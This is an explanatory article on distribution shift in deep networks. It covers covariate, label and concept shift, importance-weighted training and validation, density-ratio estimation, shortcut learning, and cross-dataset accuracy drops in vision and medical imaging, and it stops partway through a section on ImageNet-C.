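# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution failure in deep networks, and why they led to audits of learned features

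## Training data, test data and learned features

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning system's training data and the data it receives in use. A program that learned to find pneumonia in one hospital's chest X-rays often becomes less accurate at another hospital, where the scanner may be different, the patients may be older, or there may be a winter epidemic. Statisticians worked on this problem well before deep neural networks became common, and they mostly treated it as a change in the inputs that a good method should allow for. Another explanation gained support around 2020, in which the network had learned the wrong cue during training and the new data merely revealed it. If that explanation is right, measuring how often a network is correct isn't enough. Someone also has to do a feature audit, which is an examination of which properties of the input the network's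 answers depend on.

### Classifiers, losses and features

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". To train one, engineers collect labelled examples and choose a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, a number that measures how bad the output is when the right label is $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Engineers usually train networks on a smoother loss called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. This loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

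What the engineers want is a low risk, meaning a low average loss over the whole distribution $P$ of inputs and labels:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, nobody ever has the exact form of $P$. So training minimises the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

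This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It is simply ordinary training under a formal name.

In a deep network, a long stack of layers turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, and a last layer takes weighted sums of those numbers to give each class a score, $f(x) = W\varphi(x) + b$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally and can use for its output, such as an edge, a texture, or a pale patch at the base of a lung.

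In older statistical work, a person chose the input variables (the "covariates"), such as age and blood pressure, and the fitting procedure only set their weights. In a deep network, ERM sets both $W$ and $\varphi$ solely to minimise the average loss on the training examples. That loss does not depend on whether a doctor would recognise the features. If a patch of fluid and a mark in the corner of the film predict the training labels equally well, a network that relies on the mark can have the same loss as one that relies on the fluid.

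### What a matched test set guarantees

Low training loss proves little, since a large enough network can memorise its examples. The standard check is to split the data at random before training and keep one part back. The part kept back is a matched test set: it comes from the same distribution as the training data. (The literature calls it an i.i.d. test set, for "independent and identically distributed".)

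Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 such images right. Each image works like the toss of a biased coin, so the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations, or 0.6 percentage points, either way, so the true accuracy very probably lies between 89.4% and 90.6%. Halving the interval would take four times as many images. Many popular benchmarks have test sets of 10,000 examples, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*.

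This is a strong guarantee for so little work, and it requires no knowledge of how the network reaches its answers. But the team must fix the classifier before looking at the test set, because if it tries twenty classifiers on the same images, one may well look good by luck. The images in use must also come from the same distribution as the test images. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the interval is still correct for the old scanner but gives no evidence about the new one, even if a million test images from the old scanner narrow it to 0.06 points.

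For that, the hospital needs a shifted test set, drawn from a different distribution on which the task still has a right answer. No formula connects the two accuracies without an added assumption. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. No one could detect this from the photographs alone, and a classifier that was more accurate before the flip is less accurate after it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that no algorithm can handle every shift. Progress depends on specifying which part of the distribution stays the same.

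### Covariate, label and concept shift

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, defined their subject as any case where the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. That joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first version combines how common each input is with how likely each label is for that input. The second combines how common each label is with how likely each input is for that label. For example, a hospital might train a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays taken of its adult patients during one summer.

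**Covariate shift.** When the hospital replaces its scanner, the images look different, so $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$ is assumed to stay the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common sources of this shift. The assumption is strong because it requires that two identical images, one from each scanner, have the same probability of pneumonia. It would fail if the new scanner showed healthy tissue in the shade of grey that the old one used for fluid. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify scanner changes separately, as "acquisition shift", and reserve their counterpart of covariate shift for changes in the patients, such as age or diet.

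**Label shift** occurs when $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. In winter, for example, flu makes pneumonia more common, but the lungs of people with pneumonia look the same as they did in summer. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use a similar example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, in which a pneumonia predictor is trained in August and then used during an outbreak.

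A little arithmetic shows the damage. Say that a certain shadow is nine times as common in X-rays of people with pneumonia as in X-rays of people without it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with that shadow a 32% chance of having it:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.05}{9 \times 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

If the winter rate is 20%, the same calculation gives 69%. A classifier that learned the summer figure perfectly will now send home people who are more likely ill than not. Someone who knows the winter rate can easily correct this by keeping the learned $p(x \mid y)$ and substituting the new $p(y)$, as Amos Storkey explains in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

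**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y \mid x)$ while the distribution of images stays the same. It happens, for example, when a hospital adopts a new rule for what counts as pneumonia and its radiologists start to mark faint shadows that they used to pass over. Castro and colleagues describe the same problem between clinics that use different grading scales, or between senior radiologists and trainees. They see no clear remedy without further assumptions, and suggest that relabeling the data may be necessary.

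| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | The pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | New scanner |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Flu season |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | Nothing in general | New diagnostic rule |

The categories in the table can overlap. In the flu example, the chance of pneumonia given the shadow rose from 32% to 69%, so $p(y \mid x)$ changed and the flu season could also be called a concept shift. In practice, people use "label shift" when the class frequencies account for the whole change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found that some earlier papers defined covariate shift as a change that leaves $p(y \mid x)$ the same, while another defined it as a change in $p(y \mid x)$. They proposed using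 "covariate shift" only for tasks where the input causes the label. For example, smoking habits affect the risk of lung cancer, and a smoking ban changes the habits without changing the risk that goes with each habit. Label shift applies to tasks where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Castro and colleagues test whether an image causes its label by asking if editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would have changed a radiologist's reading but not a laboratory result. The same X-ray can therefore call for different assumptions depending on who supplied its label.

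The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability density. The summer data came from adults, so X-rays of infants lie outside the support of the training distribution. The classical correction for covariate shift gives each training example an importance weight, its test density divided by its training density. This cannot make up for the missing infant X-rays, because it only reweights the adult ones. Castro and colleagues therefore say that learning under covariate shift makes sense only where the variety in the training data covers the support of the test distribution.

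### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Papers on this subject often use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two different situations. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a self-driving car whose vision system was trained on images from sunny days. The system should still recognize a car in the snow as a car, even though it looks unfamiliar. But if "deer" was never among the classes, any label the system gives a deer will be wrong, so it should decline to answer.

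The snowy car belongs in a shifted test set, and classifying it correctly is OOD generalisation. The deer is an OOD input. It is unlike the training data and may belong to none of the known classes, and noticing it is OOD detection. In the hospital example, an X-ray from another clinic corresponds to the snowy car, and an X-ray of a knee corresponds to the deer. Writers do not always separate the two cases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "out-of-distribution" for any difference between the training and test distributions, whereas *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work on detection uses it only for new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats shifted conditions and new classes as separate axes, so an input can differ in both ways, as with a bicycle at night when bicycles are not a known class.

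The difference matters because training a network to reject foreign images can make it worse at classifying corrupted images of familiar things. Bai and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an earlier detection method, which also uses unlabelled images and trains the network to flag as many of them as possible as foreign. Their unlabelled set mixed ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothes. The network mistook fewer than 0.2% of the clothes for digits, but it classified only 88.1% of the corrupted digits correctly, compared with 97.9% of the clean ones. They suggest that the training had pushed the corrupted digits to the foreign side along with the clothes. When they changed the method to leave a margin around the clean digits, accuracy on the corrupted ones rose to 96.5%.

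### The cow and the grass

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well on grass but fail when the cows are elsewhere, such as on a beach. Most of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass was a good predictor of "cow". This is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such an unintended feature, and so does well on test sets that resemble the training data but fails on shifted ones.

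High overall accuracy can conceal a model's reliance on a shortcut. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 475 of the 500 cows are on grass and 25 are on sand, and the proportions are reversed for the 500 camels. A rule that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel is right 950 times. It scores about 95% on a test set with the same proportions, with a narrow confidence interval. But it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass, so its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of animal and ground, is zero.

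If half of each species then stands on each kind of ground, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%. Given the whole photograph, this is covariate shift, because a cow on sand is plainly still a cow and so the probability that the animal is a cow has not changed. Given only the grass, that probability has fallen from 95% to 50%, which is concept shift. The right name therefore depends on which feature is considered, and the concept shift is what causes errors in a network that relies on grass.

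An example in *Dive into Deep Learning* can also be described in two ways. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. Any classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, without detecting the disease at all. The textbook reasonably calls this extreme covariate shift, because the test would be used on healthy older men and the training data included none. One could equally say that the classifier would have learned to recognise students. The first description suggests collecting or reweighting blood samples, while the second suggests finding out what the classifier responds to. Whenever accuracy falls on new data, the failure can similarly be attributed to a change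 in the data or to the network having learned the wrong thing.

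## Covariate shift and reweighting, 2000 to 2012

Statisticians correct for a change in the data much as pollsters correct for an unrepresentative sample. If pensioners make up 20% of a country but 40% of the people who answered a poll, the pollster counts each pensioner's answer as half an answer and everyone else's as one and a third. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied this idea to fitting models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), and gave sample surveys and designed experiments as typical uses. Masashi Sugiyama of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and several co-authors then developed it into a set of methods for machine learning, which Sugiyama and Kawanabe collected in the book *Machine learning in non-stationary environments* (2012).

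### A straight line through a curve

The book's first chapter, *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, introduces the method with a graph. The training points lie on the left and the test points on the right, and both follow the same curve. Ordinary least squares gives the straight line with the smallest total squared error on the training points. That line passes close to the training points but misses the test points, because a straight line can't follow the whole curve and this one is fitted mainly to the part where most of the training points are.

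The correction multiplies each training point's squared error by its importance weight:

$$\min_{a,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\,(a x_i + b - y_i)^2$$

For an example of this kind in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) drew 150 training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and test inputs from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. A training point at $x=1$, the center of the training distribution, then has a weight of about 0.0007, while a point at 1.5 has a weight of 0.45 and a point at 2 has a weight of nearly 15. The weighted fit, which requires no test labels, almost ignores the left half of the graph, and its line follows the curve where the test points will be.

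However, the line now depends on very few points. Half of the test inputs fall beyond $x=2$, but only about 2% of the training inputs do, or three or four out of 150. Sugiyama and colleagues call this "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training data are scarce but not absent.

*Introduction and Problem Formulation* also notes that if nothing connects the training data with the test data, the training data give no information about the test data. Here the connection is the covariate-shift assumption that the curve relating inputs to outputs stays the same even if the distribution of inputs changes.

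### Why the weighted loss equals the test loss

The correction works for any loss and any classifier $f$, and the proof takes only a few lines. Start with the average weighted loss over the training distribution and write it as an integral:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] = \iint \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\;p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy$$

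The training density appears once in the denominator and once as a factor, so it cancels:

$$= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\;p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The right-hand side is the risk in use, which nobody could compute directly without test labels. The left-hand side is an average over training data, so anyone with the weights can estimate it. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, connect reweighting with importance sampling, a technique from around 1950 for computing averages over a distribution that is hard to sample from.

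The derivation requires two conditions. First, the label rule $p(y \mid x)$ must be the same in training and in use. If the hospital has changed its definition of pneumonia since training, the last integral combines the new patients with the old definition, so the result isn't the classifier's actual risk in use. Second, the support of the training distribution must contain the support of the test distribution, so that the ratio is finite for every input. The infant X-rays violated this condition. When it fails, the weighted average omits the classifier's errors on inputs missing from the training distribution.

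An engineer can only partly check these conditions. They can use unlabelled test inputs to find examples unlike any in the training set, but not to tell whether the label rule has changed. Still, the method was attractive because it didn't need test labels. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, has plenty of new X-rays long before a radiologist has annotated them.

Minimising the weighted average loss in place of the ordinary one is importance-weighted ERM:

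$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

### When the weights make a difference

Under covariate shift, ordinary ERM minimises the wrong average, but it can still find the right classifier if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and output exactly. A straight line is a misspecified model of a curve. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* proves that the density ratio gives the best weights for a misspecified model as the amount of data grows without limit. For a correctly specified model, equal weights are best in the same limit, so plain ERM is the right method.

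Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short explanation of the second result. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter setting that matches the true rule, and let the loss be cross-entropy. At any single input $x$, the expected loss of another setting $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Averaging over inputs gives

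$$R(\theta) - R(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

An average of non-negative numbers is non-negative whatever the proportions of the inputs. So $\theta^*$ is the best setting for the training inputs, the test inputs and any mixture of them. Reweighting can't improve on it, and with a finite sample it only adds noise.

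When a model is misspecified, no single set of parameters fits best across all inputs. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, for example, the best line for the left side differs from the best line for the right, so the result depends on which errors count more. Importance weights make errors count more where inputs are more common in the test data than in the training data.

All this assumes unlimited data. Shimodaira found that with a moderate sample, the best weights lie somewhere between equal weights and the full density ratio. *Introduction and Problem Formulation* treats every practical model as misspecified to some degree, but restricts the theory to models that are roughly right, because there is no point in analysing one that is hopelessly wrong, such as a straight line fitted to a rapidly oscillating function.

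### Flattened weights and weighted validation

Large weights make the result depend heavily on a few examples, so a slightly different training set can give a very different fit. Shimodaira's way of softening this was to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_\lambda(x) = \left(\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the full correction, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is ordinary ERM. Values in between pull the weights toward 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a weight of 100 becomes 10 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1. The fit is more stable, but it no longer minimises an unbiased estimate of the test loss. Kimura and Hino describe an alternative from 2013 that divides the test density by a mixture of the training and test densities. If the test density makes up a tenth of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

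The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is cross-validation. An engineer splits the training data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, measures the loss on the tenth, repeats this for each part and averages the results. The engineer then chooses the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest average loss. Under covariate shift this favours the wrong values, because the held-out examples also come from the training distribution. In the straight-line example, they lie mostly on the left of the graph, so the line that fits the left has the lowest loss.

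The 2007 paper's solution is importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out loss by its importance weight before averaging. If the procedure holds out one example at a time, the expected score equals the test risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof applies the cancellation above to an example the model hasn't seen. It doesn't depend on the loss, the model or the training method, and Sugiyama and colleagues list multi-layer perceptrons, a basic form of neural network, among the models it covers.

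They ran the straight-line example 1,000 times, choosing $\lambda$ from eleven values each time. The average squared error on test data was 0.356 when they chose $\lambda$ by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. Choosing by test error, which is impossible in practice, gave 0.069. The gap was smaller in an artificial classification problem, where the error rate was 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 10.8% with weighted cross-validation. The best possible rate was 9.0%.

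An unbiased estimate is right on average over many data sets, but an engineer has only one. The authors acknowledge that their proof therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice of model. Kimura and Hino also cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

### Day and night images

A small example shows what the weights do to a choice between two classifiers. A team has 1,000 labelled images, 900 taken by day and 100 by night, and uses cross-validation to compare two models. In use, half of the images will come from each time of day. Suppose that night images in use look like the night images in the training set, and likewise for the day. Then each image's weight is simply the ratio of the shares:

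$$w_{\text{day}} = \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.556, \qquad w_{\text{night}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5$$

| | Error by day | Error by night | Ordinary validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Ordinary validation selects model A because night images count for a tenth of the score. Weighted validation raises their share to half and selects model B, which will make half as many mistakes in use.

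The price is precision, since half of the weighted score now depends on 100 images. A common way to express this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give a roughly equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} = 360$$

The team's 1,000 images have an effective sample size of about 360. The standard error of model A's score rises from about 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, which is still small enough to compare the two models because they are 8 points apart. For the straight line, the same calculation gives the 150 training points an effective sample size of only about 10.

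Flattening is a compromise between the two scores. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights become 0.745 and 2.24, and the night images carry a quarter of the total weight. After division by the total weight, model A scores 9% and model B 7%, so the team still picks the better model, and the effective sample size is 800. But neither score accurately predicts the error in use, and model A's is further off.

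Precision falls quickly as night images become rarer. If ten of the 1,000 images were taken at night, each has a weight of 50 and the effective sample size is about 40. If only one was, its weight is 500 and the effective sample size is 4, so the whole assessment of night performance depends on one image.

Without night images, the method has no night errors to weight. Each daytime image has a weight of 0.5, so model A's weighted error is 1%, half its daytime error, because the night half of the test distribution contributes no errors. Dividing by the total weight gives 2%, the daytime error. Model A has the lower estimated error either way. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, since 1,000 equal weights give the maximum value of 1,000. The only hint is that the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1.

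This may also help explain why weighted estimates are so often too low. If one image in a thousand shows a night scene, about 37% of random samples of 1,000 images will contain none and so miss every night-time error. The rare samples with several night images offset these misses on average, but most teams will not draw one.

### Estimating the weights

The day-and-night weights were easy to find because each image belonged to one of two groups with known shares. Usually there are only two sets of inputs, one from training and one from use, and someone has to estimate the ratio of their densities. Estimating each density separately and dividing is unreliable, because the number of examples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and dividing by a small, badly estimated number makes the errors larger.

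Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, compare several ways to avoid this. One of them, which they credit to Bickel and colleagues, turns the task into ordinary classification. Put the training inputs and the unlabelled test inputs together, and train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, to tell which pile each input came from. By Bayes' rule, the importance weight is the odds that the input came from the test pile, adjusted for the sizes of the piles:

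$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}}\cdot\frac{p(\text{test}\mid x)}{p(\text{train}\mid x)}$$

Suppose the team adds 1,000 unlabelled images from use, half of them taken at night. The combined set has 600 night images, 500 from use and 100 from training, so an accurate classifier would give odds of 5 to 1 that a night image came from use. Because the training set and the set from use are the same size, these odds equal the image's weight. A night image therefore has a weight of 5, and a day image has a weight of 500/900, or about 0.556.

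Sugiyama's group developed a different method, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure or KLIEP, which first appeared in Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*. It represents the weight function as a sum of smooth bumps centred on some of the test inputs, each with a height of zero or more:

$$\hat{w}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{b} \alpha_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

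Multiplying the training density by the right weights would give the test density exactly. KLIEP therefore chooses the heights $\alpha_k$ so that $\hat{w}(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is as close as possible to $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ in KL divergence. Most of that expression doesn't depend on the heights and drops out, which leaves a problem with no densities in it:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} \log \hat{w}(x_j^{\text{test}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{train}}} \hat{w}(x_i^{\text{train}}) = 1$$

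The first part pushes the weights up wherever test inputs occur. The constraint keeps their average over the training inputs at 1. Without it, they could grow without limit. For the day-and-night images, the problem is to maximise $\tfrac12\log w_{\text{day}} + \tfrac12\log w_{\text{night}}$ subject to $0.9\,w_{\text{day}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{night}} = 1$, and the solution is again 0.556 and 5. The problem is convex, so a numerical search can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. The procedure chooses the width $\sigma$ of the bumps by holding out some test inputs and checking how high the fitted weights are there, which uses no labelled data.

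The 2008 paper tests the methods on nine standard data sets with 7 to 21 input variables. The authors created the shift artificially by making examples with a low value of one variable rarer in the test set, and they trained on only 100 examples. Relative to an error of 1 for unweighted training, KLIEP averaged 0.95. Separate estimation of the two densities and logistic regression each averaged 1.07, which is worse than no correction. KLIEP reduced the error on every data set, with results from 0.86 to 0.99, but the improvement was often small compared with the variation between runs.

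### Brain signals and faces

Sugiyama and his co-authors also tried the theory on brain-computer interfaces, where shift occurs naturally. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity while a person prepares to move, for example, the left or right hand, and a classifier turns the signal into one of two commands. The signals change between sessions. Li, Kambara and colleagues (2010), in *Application of Covariate Shift Adaptation Techniques in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, attribute this to causes including fatigue, wandering attention, differences in electrode placement and changes in electrical impedance.

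The 2007 paper has 14 data sets from five people, each with 280 labelled training examples from an earlier session. The authors estimated the weights from unlabelled signals in the first half of a later session and tested the classifier on the second half. The classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary and was already standard in this field. The inputs had only two to six dimensions, so the authors could fit a normal distribution to each session and take the ratio of the two densities.

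The weighted classifier, with $\lambda$ chosen by weighted cross-validation, beat the ordinary one on five data sets, lost on one and tied on eight. The average error over the 14 data sets fell from 19.6% to 18.9%, and the best choice of $\lambda$ each time would have given 18.2%. The largest gain was from 22.5% to 17.5%, but the paper lists only 30 test examples for that data set, so the gain amounts to one or two more correct answers. Weighted cross-validation chose a better $\lambda$ than ordinary cross-validation three times and never chose a worse one.

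Within each person's data, weighting tended to help more when the measured shift was larger, but the pattern was loose. For the third subject, the biggest gain came in the session with the smallest shift. The fourth subject had the largest shift in the study, but the chosen $\lambda$ was 0 in all three of that subject's sessions, which means no weighting. A large change in the inputs does not by itself show that reweighting will help, because the boundary that suited the old signals may suit the new ones just as well, or the rule relating signals to labels may have changed too.

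The book's chapter on applications also covers speaker identification, language processing, robot control and estimating people's ages from photographs of their faces. Software could already estimate age well from frontal faces in steady light, but it did worse under the lighting of real locations. Ueki, Sugiyama and Ihara (2010) used KLIEP to give more weight to laboratory photographs that were more typical of real locations, then fitted a weighted least-squares model with a penalty on large coefficients. They report that this was useful for real-world age estimation.

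A change in lighting fits one assumption of the theory, because it doesn't change a person's age. The support condition is harder to meet. Reweighting can give more weight to the few laboratory photographs with strong shadows, but if every laboratory photograph had even lighting, there would be no shadowed examples to reweight, just as the team in the earlier example had no night images.

### The objection from flexible models

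Shimodaira's result about correctly specified models suggests an objection to reweighting, which Sugiyama and colleagues discuss in their 2008 paper. If weights matter in the long run only when the model is too simple to express the truth, one could use a more complex model and leave out the weights. A flexible enough curve would follow the true one on both the left and the right.

They reply that an overly complex model has high variance. With limited data it also fits the noise, so its predictions change greatly from one training sample to the next. In practice someone must find a model that is complex enough but not too complex, usually by cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, so it needs importance weights. Choosing a model therefore requires the weights even if, as the objection holds, training does not, and they conclude that estimating the weights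 is "indispensable".

The reply concedes that a sufficiently flexible model, once chosen, gains nothing from weighted training in the long run. In the paper's experiments, the authors limited their models to 50 bumps because they wanted to study misspecified models, and they state that weighting has no advantage for over-specified ones. The remaining argument is about finite data, and it is convincing for the cases they had in mind, with 100 or 280 training examples and a real danger of overfitting.

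Later work narrowed the objection. Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that misspecified models can need weighting even if they are non-parametric, meaning that their complexity grows with the data. Flexibility also doesn't remove the support condition, because the data don't constrain a flexible curve where there are no training points. But the 2008 reply assumes that an extremely flexible model can't predict well, and deep networks put that assumption in doubt because they can fit all their training examples and often still predict well.

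## How far accuracy falls on changed data, from 2011

The evidence that very flexible models predict well came from test sets drawn from the same source as the training data. Measuring their accuracy on other data requires labelled examples from a second source. By 2011, computer-vision researchers had built a dozen popular collections of labelled photos, but almost nobody trained a model on one collection and tested it on another.

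### Swapping photo collections

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) first took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier scored 61%, against a chance level of 20%. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

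They then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six. Each classifier used the same standard method, which predates deep learning, and was trained on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. They measured average precision, which reaches 100 when the classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one. The mean was 53.4 when classifiers were tested on the collection they were trained on, and 27.5 when they were tested on the others.

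That mean covers very different cases. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. When the task was finding people, the PASCAL classifier scored higher on the other collections (27.1) than on its own (20.7), because two of the others contain much easier pictures. So a fall in score between two test sets combines the effect of poorly suited training data with the effect of harder images.

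One way to separate them is to keep the test images and change the training collection. On PASCAL's car images, the classifier trained on PASCAL scored 35.2, while those trained on the other five collections averaged 22.7. Training on a different collection therefore lowered the score on average, but the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, slightly above PASCAL's own.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including photographers' habits and inconsistent labels. They tested one of these, the choice of "not a car" images. When they drew these images from all six collections, scores on three of the test sets fell by about 20%. Deep networks became the dominant method for image recognition soon afterwards, but *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) still described generalisation across large collections as an open problem.

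### New cameras and new hospitals

Swapping collections changes nearly everything at once, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) changed much less. Its images came from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest, which recorded much the same species. Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so no photographer chooses the angle or the moment.

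The network trained on 13,553 images taken on even-numbered days at ten sites. The matched test used images from odd-numbered days at the same sites, which kept the season the same, and the shifted test used images from nine new sites. The new sites differed mostly in background, lighting and viewpoint.

| Images | Error at the training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
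| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping halves the gap, from 22 points to 11, so the surroundings clearly matter. But the error still more than doubles, which means that removing most of the background doesn't solve the problem. Beery and colleagues also checked whether the new sites simply had a different mix of species. The overall mix was similar, so label shift probably doesn't explain the result. (The cow on the beach appears in this paper too. A commercial recognition service was 99% confident of a cow in a pasture, but for a cow by the sea its top labels were things like "water" and "seashore".)

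The same problem occurs in hospitals, where the stakes are higher. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. They tested it on other X-rays from those two places, then on X-rays from Indiana, where the patients and equipment were different. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. Guessing would give 0.5.

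Part of that fall occurs because the matched score was inflated. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. In the study, networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, but that ability doesn't help when every patient comes from Indiana.

### Three ways to change ImageNet

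ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and for most of the 2010s it was the main test of image classifiers. In 2019 three groups built altered versions of its test.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, kept the photographs and damaged them. Their ImageNet-C applies fifteen corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. Since the objects and labels stay the same, there is no doubt about what changed. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified 24% of the clean images and about 60% of the corrupted ones. For each corruption $c$, the benchmark adds up a network's errors $E$ over the five strengths $s$ and compares them with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

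$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

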